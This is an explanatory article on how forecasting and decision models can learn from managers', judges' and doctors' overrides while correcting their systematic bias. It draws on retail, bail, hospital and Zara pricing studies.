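# Training a model on managers' overrides while correcting the managers' bias

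## What is an override, and how can a model learn from one?

An override is a value or decision that a person puts in place of a model's recommendation. Suppose a forecasting model predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of a product next month. The shop's manager thinks this is too low and enters 150. The shop stocks 150 units, and customers buy 124.

The model was 24 units too low and the manager 26 too high, so they were about equally accurate. The manager was right that demand would beat the forecast, but she raised the forecast by about twice as much as needed. A company that stores thousands of such records can train its model on them, but it must decide how closely the model should follow numbers like the manager's 150.

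Many organisations work this way. In demand forecasting, software often produces a first forecast, which planners then review. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the research on this routine, including the problems of bias, overreaction and undocumented changes. Judges do something similar with risk scores, and doctors with medication alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts. People call this arrangement "human in the loop", meaning that a person sees the model's output and can change or stop it before anyone acts on it. The term covers planners who check every line as well as those who approve the whole list at once.

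Four symbols are enough to describe the record.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Recommendation | What the model proposes before a person intervenes | 100 |
| M | Override | What the person puts in its place | 150 |
| A | Adjustment | The size and direction of a numerical override, A = M − F | +50 |
| Y | Outcome | What later happened | 124 |

Some overrides have no size. When a judge releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain, F and M are decisions rather than numbers, so A can't be computed.

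If the software overwrites the original forecast F with the manager's figure M, nobody can recover the adjustment A. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, avoids this by keeping the original forecast and creating a new version for each adjustment. It also stores the reason for the adjustment, the supporting evidence, who made it and when. *Against Your Better Judgment*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concluded that many organisations would forecast better if they made managers justify adjustments in writing and then checked the results.

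### What goes into an adjustment

An adjustment usually mixes three things:

A = private information + systematic bias + noise

Private information is relevant knowledge that the manager has and the model's data lack. In the formula, it stands for the change in the forecast that this knowledge would justify. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from clinics in developing countries. A clinic that has run out of a contraceptive dispenses none of it, so its records understate demand, and the local planner knows this. She may also know that a product is about to be dropped from the range.

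Systematic bias is error that recurs in the same direction under the same conditions, such as a manager's habit of adding too much to the forecast before every holiday. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that an analyst can in principle work out the direction and size of this bias because it recurs. Noise is the rest of the error, which would have been different if the manager had looked at the same forecast on another day. It has no predictable direction and averages out over many cases.

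Bias and noise add to error in the same way. In an interview published by Nesterak as *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist explains that mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose a manager's figures run 20 units too high on average and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 10. Leaving aside swings in demand that no one could foresee, her mean squared error is 400 + 100 = 500. Removing the bias would reduce it to 100.

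The manager's +50 might then break down into 24 units for a local promotion she had heard about, 20 units of habitual optimism and 6 units of chance. These figures are invented, and a real record holds only the total.

The formula also leaves out the case where a manager has no extra facts but reads the shared data better than the model does. Singh and colleagues, who work on software for managing chronic disease, treat this case separately because it needs a different fix. If a doctor overrides the model because the patient has admitted to not taking the medicine, the developer should add that fact to the model's inputs. If she has the same information as the model but draws a different conclusion, the developer can train on her disagreement directly.

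### Three uses of the record

The simplest way to learn from an override is to copy it. The developer treats M as the right answer and trains the model to produce 150 for inputs like those that gave 100. Copying doesn't require outcome data, so it is attractive where outcomes arrive late or never. But it assumes that the managers are right, at least on average.

A model that learns to copy a manager's overrides averages out most of the noise over many overrides, but it keeps the bias, which pushes in the same direction each time. If the manager acts on information the model lacks, the model spreads the effect of that information across all cases. Suppose a manager correctly adds 50 in the one month out of five that has a promotion, but the data don't record promotions. A model that copies her as closely as it can will add 10 to every month, which is too little when there is a promotion and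 too much when there is none. Copying therefore works best for judgment based on data the model also has.

A more cautious version copies experts only where they agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) develops such a method and openly assumes that consistency indicates correctness. But experts can also agree because they share a mistaken belief. Observed data alone cannot rule this out, unless we assume that the experts were all pursuing some narrow outcome that the data record.

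Alternatively, the developer can keep Y as the target and feed the adjustment to the model as one more input. In its plainest form the prediction is

predicted Y = F + c + w × A

where c corrects any constant error and w is the discount weight, the fraction of the adjustment that the model lets through. With w = 1 and c = 0 the model accepts the override whole; with w = 0 it ignores the manager. If past records show that about half of a typical adjustment comes true, the fitted w is near 0.5, and the manager's 150 turns into a forecast of 125.

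The manager does not have to be accurate for this use. Someone who reliably exaggerates by a factor of two is as helpful as someone who gets it right, since the model can halve her adjustments. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* argues that human forecasts can improve an algorithm as inputs even when they are less accurate than the algorithm's own. *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero, 2010) found that about 10% of the error in adjusted forecasts at consumer-goods distributors was systematic and predictable, mainly from the adjustment itself, which gives a model something to correct in practice. The method assumes that someone observes Y and that managers will keep erring in the same way. Managers also have to stay involved, because each new forecast needs a new A.

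The remaining use is to rate the managers. The developer estimates each manager's reliability from past overrides, then gives that manager's overrides more or less influence on either the current decision or the next round of training. If two managers both enter 150, but one has usually moved forecasts towards actual sales and the other has usually moved them away, the system should treat the two entries differently.

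Singh and colleagues build their proposal around this idea. Each clinician k receives a capability score κ between 0 and 1 for each field of medicine, and her overrides enter the training with weight β₀ + β₁κ, so overrides from a clinician with a score of zero still have weight β₀. They justify this weighting with the example of a heart-failure drug that guidelines recommend but that many less experienced clinicians have never started a patient on. If 35 of 50 clinicians override the recommendation because they doubt their own skill, a model that weights all overrides equally will treat them as evidence against the drug and stop recommending it.

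Rating assumes that reliability is stable enough to estimate and, harder to satisfy, that there is something to estimate it against. In Singh and colleagues' scheme, a clinician scores well when the current model predicts her behaviour well, but the model itself learns from clinicians' behaviour. They acknowledge that this circular procedure could settle on the profession's collective bias while appearing consistent, so they propose checking the finished model against patient outcomes not used in training. Even with that check, the weighting amplifies any bias that the highest-rated clinicians share. The scheme comes from a company's operational work, and its validation was still under way when they published.

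Of these uses, only copying has no way to correct the manager. A copying model's training error is the distance between its output and M, so a model that reproduces her 26-unit overshoot gets a perfect score. A model that predicts Y from A is scored against actual sales instead, so the overshoot counts as an error. Rating managers also introduces a standard outside the single override, but the correction is only as good as that standard. Rating managers against sales can expose a bias they all share, whereas rating them against each other can only pull outliers towards the rest.

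### Overrides, demonstrations and preference labels

Two other kinds of human data resemble overrides. In a demonstration, an expert acts without seeing any recommendation, and the model learns from what she did. For a preference label, a rater picks the better of two outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually uses preference labels to train language models to give answers people favour.

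Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put these and several other kinds of feedback into one framework, written for robots. Each piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options, and better options are more likely choices:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the value of option c, the sum runs over all the options c′ that the person could have chosen, and β measures how reliably people pick the best one. At β = 0 they choose at random. Kinds of feedback differ mainly in the set of options. A rater comparing two outputs chooses between those two, while a demonstrator implicitly chooses from everything she could have done. Someone who corrects a moving robot starts from what the robot was doing and changes it.

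An override is a correction, which a developer can read strongly, as a claim that 150 was the best possible number, or weakly, as a claim that it was better than 100. In the shop example, both readings are wrong about accuracy, the weak one by two units. The weak reading may still be right about how much to order, because an empty shelf can cost a shop more than a few boxes of surplus stock. The manager may have been deciding how much to order when she typed 150.

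Seeing F also changes what the expert enters. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which people tended to enter a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and the weights were about the same whether or not they had useful private information. If F is 100, a manager who privately expected 200 and weighted the two equally would enter 150, whereas a demonstration would have recorded the 200.

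An override carries more information than a preference label, which is a single bit recording which of two outputs a rater chose. The override gives an alternative that the expert produced herself, possibly one the model would never have proposed. If it is numerical, it also gives the direction and size of the correction. In many settings an outcome follows the override, which seldom happens after a rater chooses between two chatbot answers.

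### When the manager changes nothing

An acceptance is also a record, with M = F and A = 0. Davydenko and colleagues adopt the natural convention that a zero adjustment means the experts were satisfied with the forecast and had nothing to add, but it can also mean that nobody reviewed the forecast.

An acceptance is weaker evidence that a recommendation was good if the person often accepts bad ones too. If a reviewer accepts 90% of good recommendations and 20% of bad ones, her acceptance multiplies the odds that the recommendation was good by 4.5. If she accepts 95% of both, the multiplier is 1 and her acceptance is no evidence. Singh and colleagues describe a similar clinician, who accepts 95% of recommendations without weighing them, and an experienced internist who checks kidney function and potassium before agreeing, but the log records their acceptances identically.

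*Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) develops the theory using the example of a navigation app that recommends a road that may be dangerous. The app learns about the road if a local driver avoids it, and also if he takes it when his choice was not certain in advance. Once drivers trust the app enough to follow it blindly, their compliance provides no information and the learning stalls.

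### The same number for different reasons

An override looks the same whether the manager knows better or is making a mistake. She might enter 150 because of a promotion or because she adds 50 to every December forecast. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) say experts add value by distinguishing cases that look identical to an algorithm, which also means the algorithm can't check the experts case by case. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) includes the same limit in its model of human decisions, where the algorithm has no direct access to the decision-maker's private information and the decision-maker may not share the designer's goals.

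Satopää and colleagues give an example of how closely a mistaken forecaster can resemble an informed one. Someone flips a fair coin twice, and forecasters state the probability of two heads. With no other information, the answer is 0.25. A forecaster who learns the result of the first flip says 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated coin, mistakes it for the first flip, and also says 0.5 or 0, equally often. It takes many rounds to tell the two apart, because only the informed forecaster's answers correlate with the outcomes.

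Asking managers about their overrides is of limited help in finding bias. Satopää and colleagues assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because people who want to be accurate remove the errors they know about. Kahneman thinks bias can show in a single decision, and gives the example of an employer who rejects a woman because she is a woman. We know the motive in that example, but a sales log contains at most the reason the manager chose to enter.

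With many records and their outcomes, an analyst can separate the parts on average. A long history might show that demand typically moves by half as much as this manager's adjustments predict. Next month she enters 150 again, this time because the competitor across the street has closed, and the model applies the same correction and cuts her figure to 125.

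## Do overrides contain information that the model lacks?

Overrides often contain information that the model lacks, but many also contain enough error to cancel the benefit of that information. Most researchers measure the net effect by comparing what happened with the overrides to what would have happened without them. That comparison can miss the useful knowledge of an expert who is less accurate than the model overall, so some researchers test for that knowledge separately.

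### Two experiments at spare-parts retailers

At one retailer of replacement car parts, overrides cost money. The company had built a tool that forecast demand for each product in each store, using data such as local car registrations, the weather and the product's history, and flagged weak products for removal. Its merchants, the employees who choose what the stores stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested whether the merchants were right. The retailer followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*

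Stores that followed the merchants' overrides were 5.77% less profitable than stores that ignored them. The stores were assigned at random, so the overrides are the most likely cause. But for growth-stage products, which are new to the market, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23%. They reduced it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

The researchers think merchants learn about new parts from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealerships handle its replacement parts and buy them from the manufacturer. The retailer therefore has little sales history for a new part, but the manufacturer knows how fast it is selling and may tell a merchant in casual conversation. In interviews, the researchers learned that such conversations are very common. However, the experiment did not vary which merchants talked to suppliers, so it is much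 stronger evidence that overrides helped with new products than that these conversations were the reason.

A later experiment at a spare-parts chain, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), found an overall gain. The chain's inventory algorithm takes a demand forecast as an input. Letting merchants change that forecast before the algorithm used it raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the algorithm alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products from 96 suppliers, but only 24 merchants.

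The merchants also made the forecasts more accurate. The model's error is F − Y, and after an override the error becomes F − Y + A. The variance of that new error is

var(F − Y + A) = var(F − Y) + var(A) + 2 cov(F − Y, A)

Overrides add variance of their own, var(A). Their covariance with the model's error (forecast minus outcome) is negative when managers tend to lower the forecasts that are too high and raise the ones that are too low. Overrides reduce the variance of the error only if this covariance is below −½ var(A), so a manager can know something useful and still make the forecasts worse.

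Kesavan and colleagues report a var(A) of about 2,361 and a covariance of about −2,065. The overrides therefore lowered the variance of the forecast error by twice the covariance, about 4,130, and raised it by 2,361, for a net reduction of nearly 1,770. The average adjustment was only 0.32, so hardly any of this reduction came from shifting all the forecasts up or down. The merchants were distinguishing products the algorithm had over-forecast from those it had under-forecast. From the same figures, the discount weight that minimizes the variance is 2,065 / 2,361, or about 0.87, so a model could have accepted these adjustments almost in full.

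The paper interprets this covariance as a sign of private information, but it would also appear if merchants read the shared data better than the algorithm does.

### Why the two results differ

Product age can't explain why one experiment found a loss and the other a gain, because both consisted mostly of older products. In the later experiment, only 521 of the 17,476 products (about 3%) were in the growth stage, and merchants also raised profit on established products with high margins.

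A likelier explanation is that the merchants were overriding different things. In the earlier experiment, they overrode the tool's output, which was a decision to remove a product it had identified as weak. They could disagree only by keeping the product, so any general reluctance to drop old lines would have led them to repeat the same mistake. In the later experiment, they changed an input, and the algorithm still made the stocking decision. Raising a forecast slightly too much might not have changed that decision.

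Neither experiment tested this explanation. Testing it would require giving merchants both kinds of control over comparable products. The 5.77% loss comes from comparing stores and concerns products flagged for removal, while the 4.92% gain comes from comparing products whose forecasts merchants could change with products whose forecasts they couldn't. A company therefore can't conclude from these figures that moving its managers from changing outputs to changing inputs would raise profit by ten points. In both experiments, however, merchants improved on the algorithm for new products.

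### What forecasting records add

A company that keeps F, M and Y can score the model and the manager against the same sales without running an experiment. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies and analysed them in the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products, with some variation between datasets. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones typically improved it, especially when they were large.

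Random adjustments would do worse than "just over half". An adjustment unrelated to the model's error only adds var(A) to the squared error, so over many forecasts it should increase it for nearly every product. The planners in these studies must therefore often have been correcting errors in the model's forecasts. They may not have needed private information to do so, because a planner who notices that the software always forecasts too high can improve its forecasts by lowering them all.

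Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. The planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues. Fildes and Goodwin's 2024 talk on the same data, *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, mentions a large error in the previous forecast as one thing that prompts adjustments. A planner who reacts to that error is using a number the software already has.

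Sales records may also make downward adjustments look more accurate than they were. If a planner cuts a forecast from 100 to 60 and the shop stocks 60, it can't sell more than 60, even if customers wanted more. How much this affects the pooled result depends on how often products ran out.

Experts are more likely to add information when the model has no sales history to learn from. Canyon Bicycles renews its range every season, so it has to forecast demand for products it has never sold. Its past sales are also a poor guide to demand, because bicycles often went out of stock. Nair and Huchzermeier (2024), in *Predictably Unpredictable*, built a machine-learning model that used data on comparable older products. Its error was 24% lower than that of the experts' own forecasts. When they added the experts' forecasts to the model, the error fell by a further 14%. They measured error as the sum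 of absolute forecast errors divided by total sales.

If the two reductions compound, the combined forecast had about 35% less error than the experts alone (0.76 × 0.86 ≈ 0.65). The experts were clearly less accurate than the model, but adding their forecasts still improved it. These were forecasts rather than overrides, and they came from a single company. Still, the result fits the car-parts experiments, where merchants also contributed most on products with little history.

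### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in one city between 2016 and 2020. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

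Comparing misconduct rates alone would be unfair to some judges, because a judge who releases more people may take on riskier ones. The paper therefore compares each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 85% of defendants, the comparison is with the misconduct rate that would have resulted if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but uses a different cutoff will match it exactly, so a judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking people differently.

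This comparison runs into the problem of selective labels. Some of the 85% with the lowest scores spent the period in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have missed court or been arrested. The authors fill the gap by comparing judges, whom the court assigned to cases almost at random within a given shift and period. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of people, and differences between judges reveal something about the defendants whom only some judges released.

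The authors start with all defendants whose scores fall below some cutoff. For each judge, they calculate what share of this group she released and what share of those released went on to commit misconduct. They plot the 62 judges as points, fit a line through them and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would leave no outcomes missing, so the line's height at 100% estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group. For all defendants, the estimate is 14.7%. The authors repeat this for a range of cutoffs and join the results into a curve, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any judge's release rate.

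The method depends on extending the line correctly. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line usually doesn't have to go far beyond the data. Extending it only as far as the most lenient judge, and making best- and worst-case assumptions about everyone else, still showed at least 87% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment, the share of judges doing worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct.

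The main estimate is that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion and 10% did better, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* reports the same 90% and 10%.

An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random, though the standard error is 14 points. This is possible because the defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. If these estimates are right, the judges detained people who were safer on average than those they released.

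Judges might look bad on this measure because they care about something it leaves out. But even when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike, so concern for racial fairness doesn't seem to explain the less accurate judges' poor results.

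To see what the better judges were doing, the authors split the judges into a more skilled and a less skilled group and trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the inputs the algorithm uses. The more skilled judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so their departures from it must have contained relevant information. The less skilled judges did worse than their model, so whatever else they were using hurt their decisions.

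Some of this private information was in a written report, which the judges usually used to decide before the hearing. The report included details the algorithm ignores, such as a full description of the charges and an officer's notes on mental illness or threats to a victim. A developer could turn some of these details into inputs and test whether the skilled judges still had an advantage.

### A test for private information

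Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show that an expert can know something the model doesn't even when no rescaling of her predictions would make them as accurate as the model's. They propose a test that looks for the information directly. It works like this:

1. Find pairs of cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions but leave the outcomes where they are.
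3. Calculate the expert's total error on the shuffled data. Go back to the original data and repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 1,000.
4. Count how often the shuffled predictions were at least as accurate as the real ones. If this almost never happens, conclude that the expert was using something outside the recorded inputs.

If the expert relied only on the recorded inputs, any difference between their predictions for two cases with identical inputs would be due to chance, and swapping the predictions would be as likely to improve accuracy as to reduce it.

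Suppose the data for two products are identical, so the model forecasts 100 for both. The manager enters 150 for one and 90 for the other, and they sell 124 and 95. Her squared errors add up to 26² + 5² = 701. If her two forecasts were swapped, the total would be 34² + 55² = 4,181. She overshot on the first product, but she gave the higher forecast to the product that sold more.

In general, a swap changes the squared error of a pair by

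2 × (Y₁ − Y₂) × (M₁ − M₂)

This is positive whenever the manager gave the higher figure to the product with the higher sales. If she adds 20 to every forecast, M₁ − M₂ doesn't change, and if she doubles every difference, its sign stays the same. The test can therefore find information in her overrides even if she has a strong systematic bias, as long as the bias doesn't change which product she ranks higher.

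Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract at three hospitals. Doctors often assess these patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers treated a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days or, if sent home, return within 30 days. They compared the doctors' decisions with rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

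| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Admitting every patient with a score above 1 would have been correct more often than the doctors' decisions were, and would have missed hardly any more patients in danger. A hospital that looked only at accuracy might replace the doctors with this rule.

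The swap test suggests that the doctors knew something beyond the model's nine inputs. It used 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients made no difference, because the decisions were the same or the outcomes were. In the 44 pairs where it did matter, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have the bad outcome and sent the other home 42 times, and had done the reverse only twice. If they had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, such a lopsided split would almost never have occurred.

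A positive result means that no algorithm trained only on those inputs can capture everything in the expert's predictions. That alone doesn't justify giving the expert the final say, because the doctors passed the test with 55% of their decisions correct, and their extra knowledge showed in 44 pairs out of 1,000. It may also be possible to add the expert's knowledge to the model. If the doctors were considering whether patients took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which the score leaves out, the hospital could add that information to the model's inputs.

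Alur and colleagues note that a developer can pair cases by the model's recommendation F instead of by the full set of inputs. Pairing by F is easier, and it tests whether the manager adds anything to that particular model. But a manager could pass this test by using the shared data better than the model does. To rule that out, the developer has to pair cases on every input the model receives, and with hundreds of inputs there may be few close matches.

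The test also assumes that the expert's prediction doesn't affect the outcome, but in a shop it often does. If the shop stocks 150 units of one product and 90 of the other because the manager predicted those sales, the first can sell 124 units and the second can't. She could therefore pass the test without knowing anything about demand. The hospital study partly avoids this problem because the emergency doctor decides whether to admit the patient, but a specialist usually decides whether to treat them urgently.

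A negative result is weaker evidence. With only 100 pairs of patients, the same doctors narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.061). A company with few recorded overrides could wrongly conclude that they contain no information the model lacks.

### What predicts a useful override

In the retail experiments, product age is the most consistent predictor of whether merchants' overrides improve accuracy. In the later experiment, merchants cut the mean squared error from 5.98 to 2.35 for growth-stage products, while it stayed at about 2.25 for established products. The growth-stage result is based on few products, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

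Overrides also added more profit on high-margin products. Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the previous year's gross margin. The top tenth produced about two-thirds of the net profit gain from overrides, and the top fifth produced 97% of it. In the third and fourth tenths from the bottom, overrides reduced profit. The larger amount of money at stake on high-margin products only partly explains this pattern, because merchants also made the forecasts for the high-margin half more accurate. Kesavan and colleagues think merchants take more care when a product matters more. Among established products, merchants changed high-margin forecasts by 17% on average and low-margin ones by 13%.

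Overrides also raised profit more on products from large suppliers, which may give merchants better information. But the forecasts for these products did not become detectably more accurate, so the evidence that merchants knew more about them is weaker than the profit figures suggest.

The direction of an adjustment is another clue to whether it contains useful information, and a company can check it before any sales come in. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, also found that upward adjustments were in the wrong direction more often than downward ones, which they attributed to optimism.

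A manager can have relevant information and still make an override that doesn't help. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* describes two experiments in which people adjusted forecasts for promotions. They knew how much promotions had raised sales on average and were given further details about the promotion. They misread these details, which also distracted them from the average. The more skilled bail judges were more selective about the information they used. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

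The better judges are hard to identify from their backgrounds. Skill had no statistically significant relationship with years of experience, gender, political affiliation or having been a prosecutor. It was also unrelated to how often a judge overrode the algorithm, so a court that limited overrides would restrict good and bad judges alike. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group, though that estimate is imprecise because there were only 62 judges.

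A judge's past performance was a better predictor. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When they predicted from the earlier half that a judge's misconduct rate would be one point above the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the later half was, on average, about 0.7 points above the algorithm's.

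## What systematic biases do overrides carry?

Some of the errors in overrides recur, as the bail judges' records suggest. A model can correct recurring errors only if it can predict them from recorded data, such as the month, the stock level or the manager's last mistake.

Suppose December sales beat the forecast by 10 units on average, and the manager adds 50 every December. She is right that December is different, but she overreacts by 40 units. An analyst can find this by checking whether the month predicts M − Y, the error that remains after the override. The same check works for any recorded fact that a manager might overreact or underreact to. The check assumes that Y is the right standard for judging the override, which isn't always true.

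### Averaging with the algorithm at a fixed weight

A manager who knows something the algorithm doesn't should move its forecast by the full effect of what she knows. If she knows nothing extra, she should usually leave it alone. As mentioned earlier, people tend instead to average the algorithm's forecast with their own:

M = (1 − k) × F + k × P, and therefore A = k × (P − F)

P is the forecast the manager would make alone, and k is the weight she gives it. Suppose k is 0.5 and F is 100. In one month she knows that a competitor has closed and expects sales of 140, but she enters 120. She trusts the algorithm too much and makes only half the adjustment her knowledge supports. The next month she has no special information, but her own rough guess is 80, so she enters 90. This time she trusts the algorithm too little and probably makes a good forecast worse.

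In the first of three experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people predicted demand for 20 products online while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Giving the algorithm's prediction a constant weight increased their prediction error by 20%–61%. In the second experiment, the researchers showed people which features the algorithm used, and error fell by 25%. In the third, they steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that people don't know what the algorithm has already taken into account.

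A working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and the AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, a radiologist who ignores the overlap counts the shadow twice and treats their agreement as stronger evidence than it is. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attribute people's weak response to AI predictions more to overconfidence in their own information than to distrust of the AI. If they are right, telling people how accurate the AI is would address the smaller part of the problem.

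If the software asks for the manager's own forecast, P, before showing her F, an analyst can measure k directly and check whether it changes when she has special knowledge. Most systems don't record P, but an analyst can still compare months in which she gave a specific reason with months in which she didn't. If k is constant, sales should differ from F by more than her adjustment when she had a good reason, and hardly at all when she had none. A model that fits one discount weight to both kinds of month will shrink adjustments that it should enlarge.

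### Clearing the stock instead of maximising revenue

At the fashion retailer Zara, one manager per country decides the price cuts for end-of-season sales. As a rule of thumb, managers used to divide the remaining stock by current weekly sales and cut the price if the stock would last beyond the end of the sale. They also merged price categories, which left them with fewer prices to set.

Zara then introduced software that recommends the prices expected to bring in the most revenue. This can mean keeping a price high and leaving some stock unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the software raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, but managers often ignored it after the wider rollout. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed their decisions in the winter 2010 sale, which covered 56 countries. Managers followed 61% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned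 the stores and 46.4% in countries where the stores were franchises. They often cut prices that the software recommended leaving unchanged.

The overrides followed the old rule. In countries with Zara's own stores, managers overrode 39% of recommendations on average. Each extra week the stock would take to sell out raised the probability of an override by 0.91 percentage points and made the average deviation from the recommended price 10.8% larger. Managers' pay rose with revenue, so Zara wasn't rewarding them for clearing stock. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that stock was more visible to managers than revenue, partly because the new screen copied the layout of the old stock reports.

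Workload also affected overrides. Each additional price category made managers of Zara's own stores 2.64 points more likely to override and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. A workload correction based on one group would therefore go in the wrong direction for the other.

Zara tried to redirect managers' attention by changing what their screen showed. In summer 2011 it began showing them their revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. Adherence didn't detectably change. In summer 2012 it added the manager's figure for the same product group in the same week of the previous year. Adherence among franchises then rose by 9.4 to 9.6 points relative to Zara's own stores, which suggests that managers had needed a comparison to interpret the revenue figure.

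Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. The managers of its own stores had helped design the changes and may have responded to them too. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by 4.7 points among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of that convergence would probably have happened anyway, because extreme results tend to move back towards the average.

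These overrides are also harder to show to be mistakes than forecast overrides are, since nobody observes the revenue at a price the shop didn't charge. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who deviated more often earned less revenue, but their countries may have differed in other ways. The successful pilot is better evidence that the software's prices were good on average. An analyst who accepts this can check whether overrides still depend on the remaining stock after controlling for the recommended price, which already takes stock into account.

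### Pressure from store owners

A manager may also override a model to please someone else. In FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole describe their study of a car-parts retailer whose managers could override a model's choice of parts for each store. The retailer supplied nearly half a million parts, but a typical store had room for about 25,000. In the product category studied, managers overrode about 48% of the model's recommendations.

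Some of the stores belonged to the company and others to independent owners. Managers reported that the independent owners worried more about cash and regarded the model as a ploy to sell them more parts. Managers were no more likely to override the model for these stores, but more of their overrides were downward, meaning that they declined to stock a part the model had recommended. The share was 37% for independent stores and 7% for company stores.

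A company that monitored only how often managers overrode the model would have missed this difference. To find it, an analyst has to compare the direction of overrides across store types, then check whether the model's errors differ in the same way. If independent stores really sold fewer of the recommended parts, the downward overrides would have been correct. But the researchers concluded that these overrides made stocking decisions worse, because many of the rejected parts would probably have sold.

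The owners weren't necessarily wrong. A part that sells once a year counts as a sale for the retailer, but it ties up the owner's cash until it sells. The researchers suggest selling on consignment, so that an owner doesn't have to pay for a part before a customer buys it. This would reduce the cash concern behind the pressure on managers, whereas a statistical correction would only override the owners' preference.

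### Repeating a costly adjustment

In *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin studied 18,192 adjustments to monthly sales forecasts at a pharmaceutical company. They found that managers whose last adjustment went badly wrong tended to err in the same direction again rather than overcorrect. For example, a manager who forecast far too high in May would tend to go too high again in June.

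They scored each adjustment by the ratio A / (Y − F). A perfect adjustment scores 1, one that is too small scores between 0 and 1, and one in the wrong direction scores below 0. The shop manager who added 50 when sales beat the forecast by 24 would score 2.1. They defined a "big loss" as a score below −1 or above 3, meaning the adjusted forecast was more than twice as far from actual sales as the model's. About a quarter of all adjustments were big losses.

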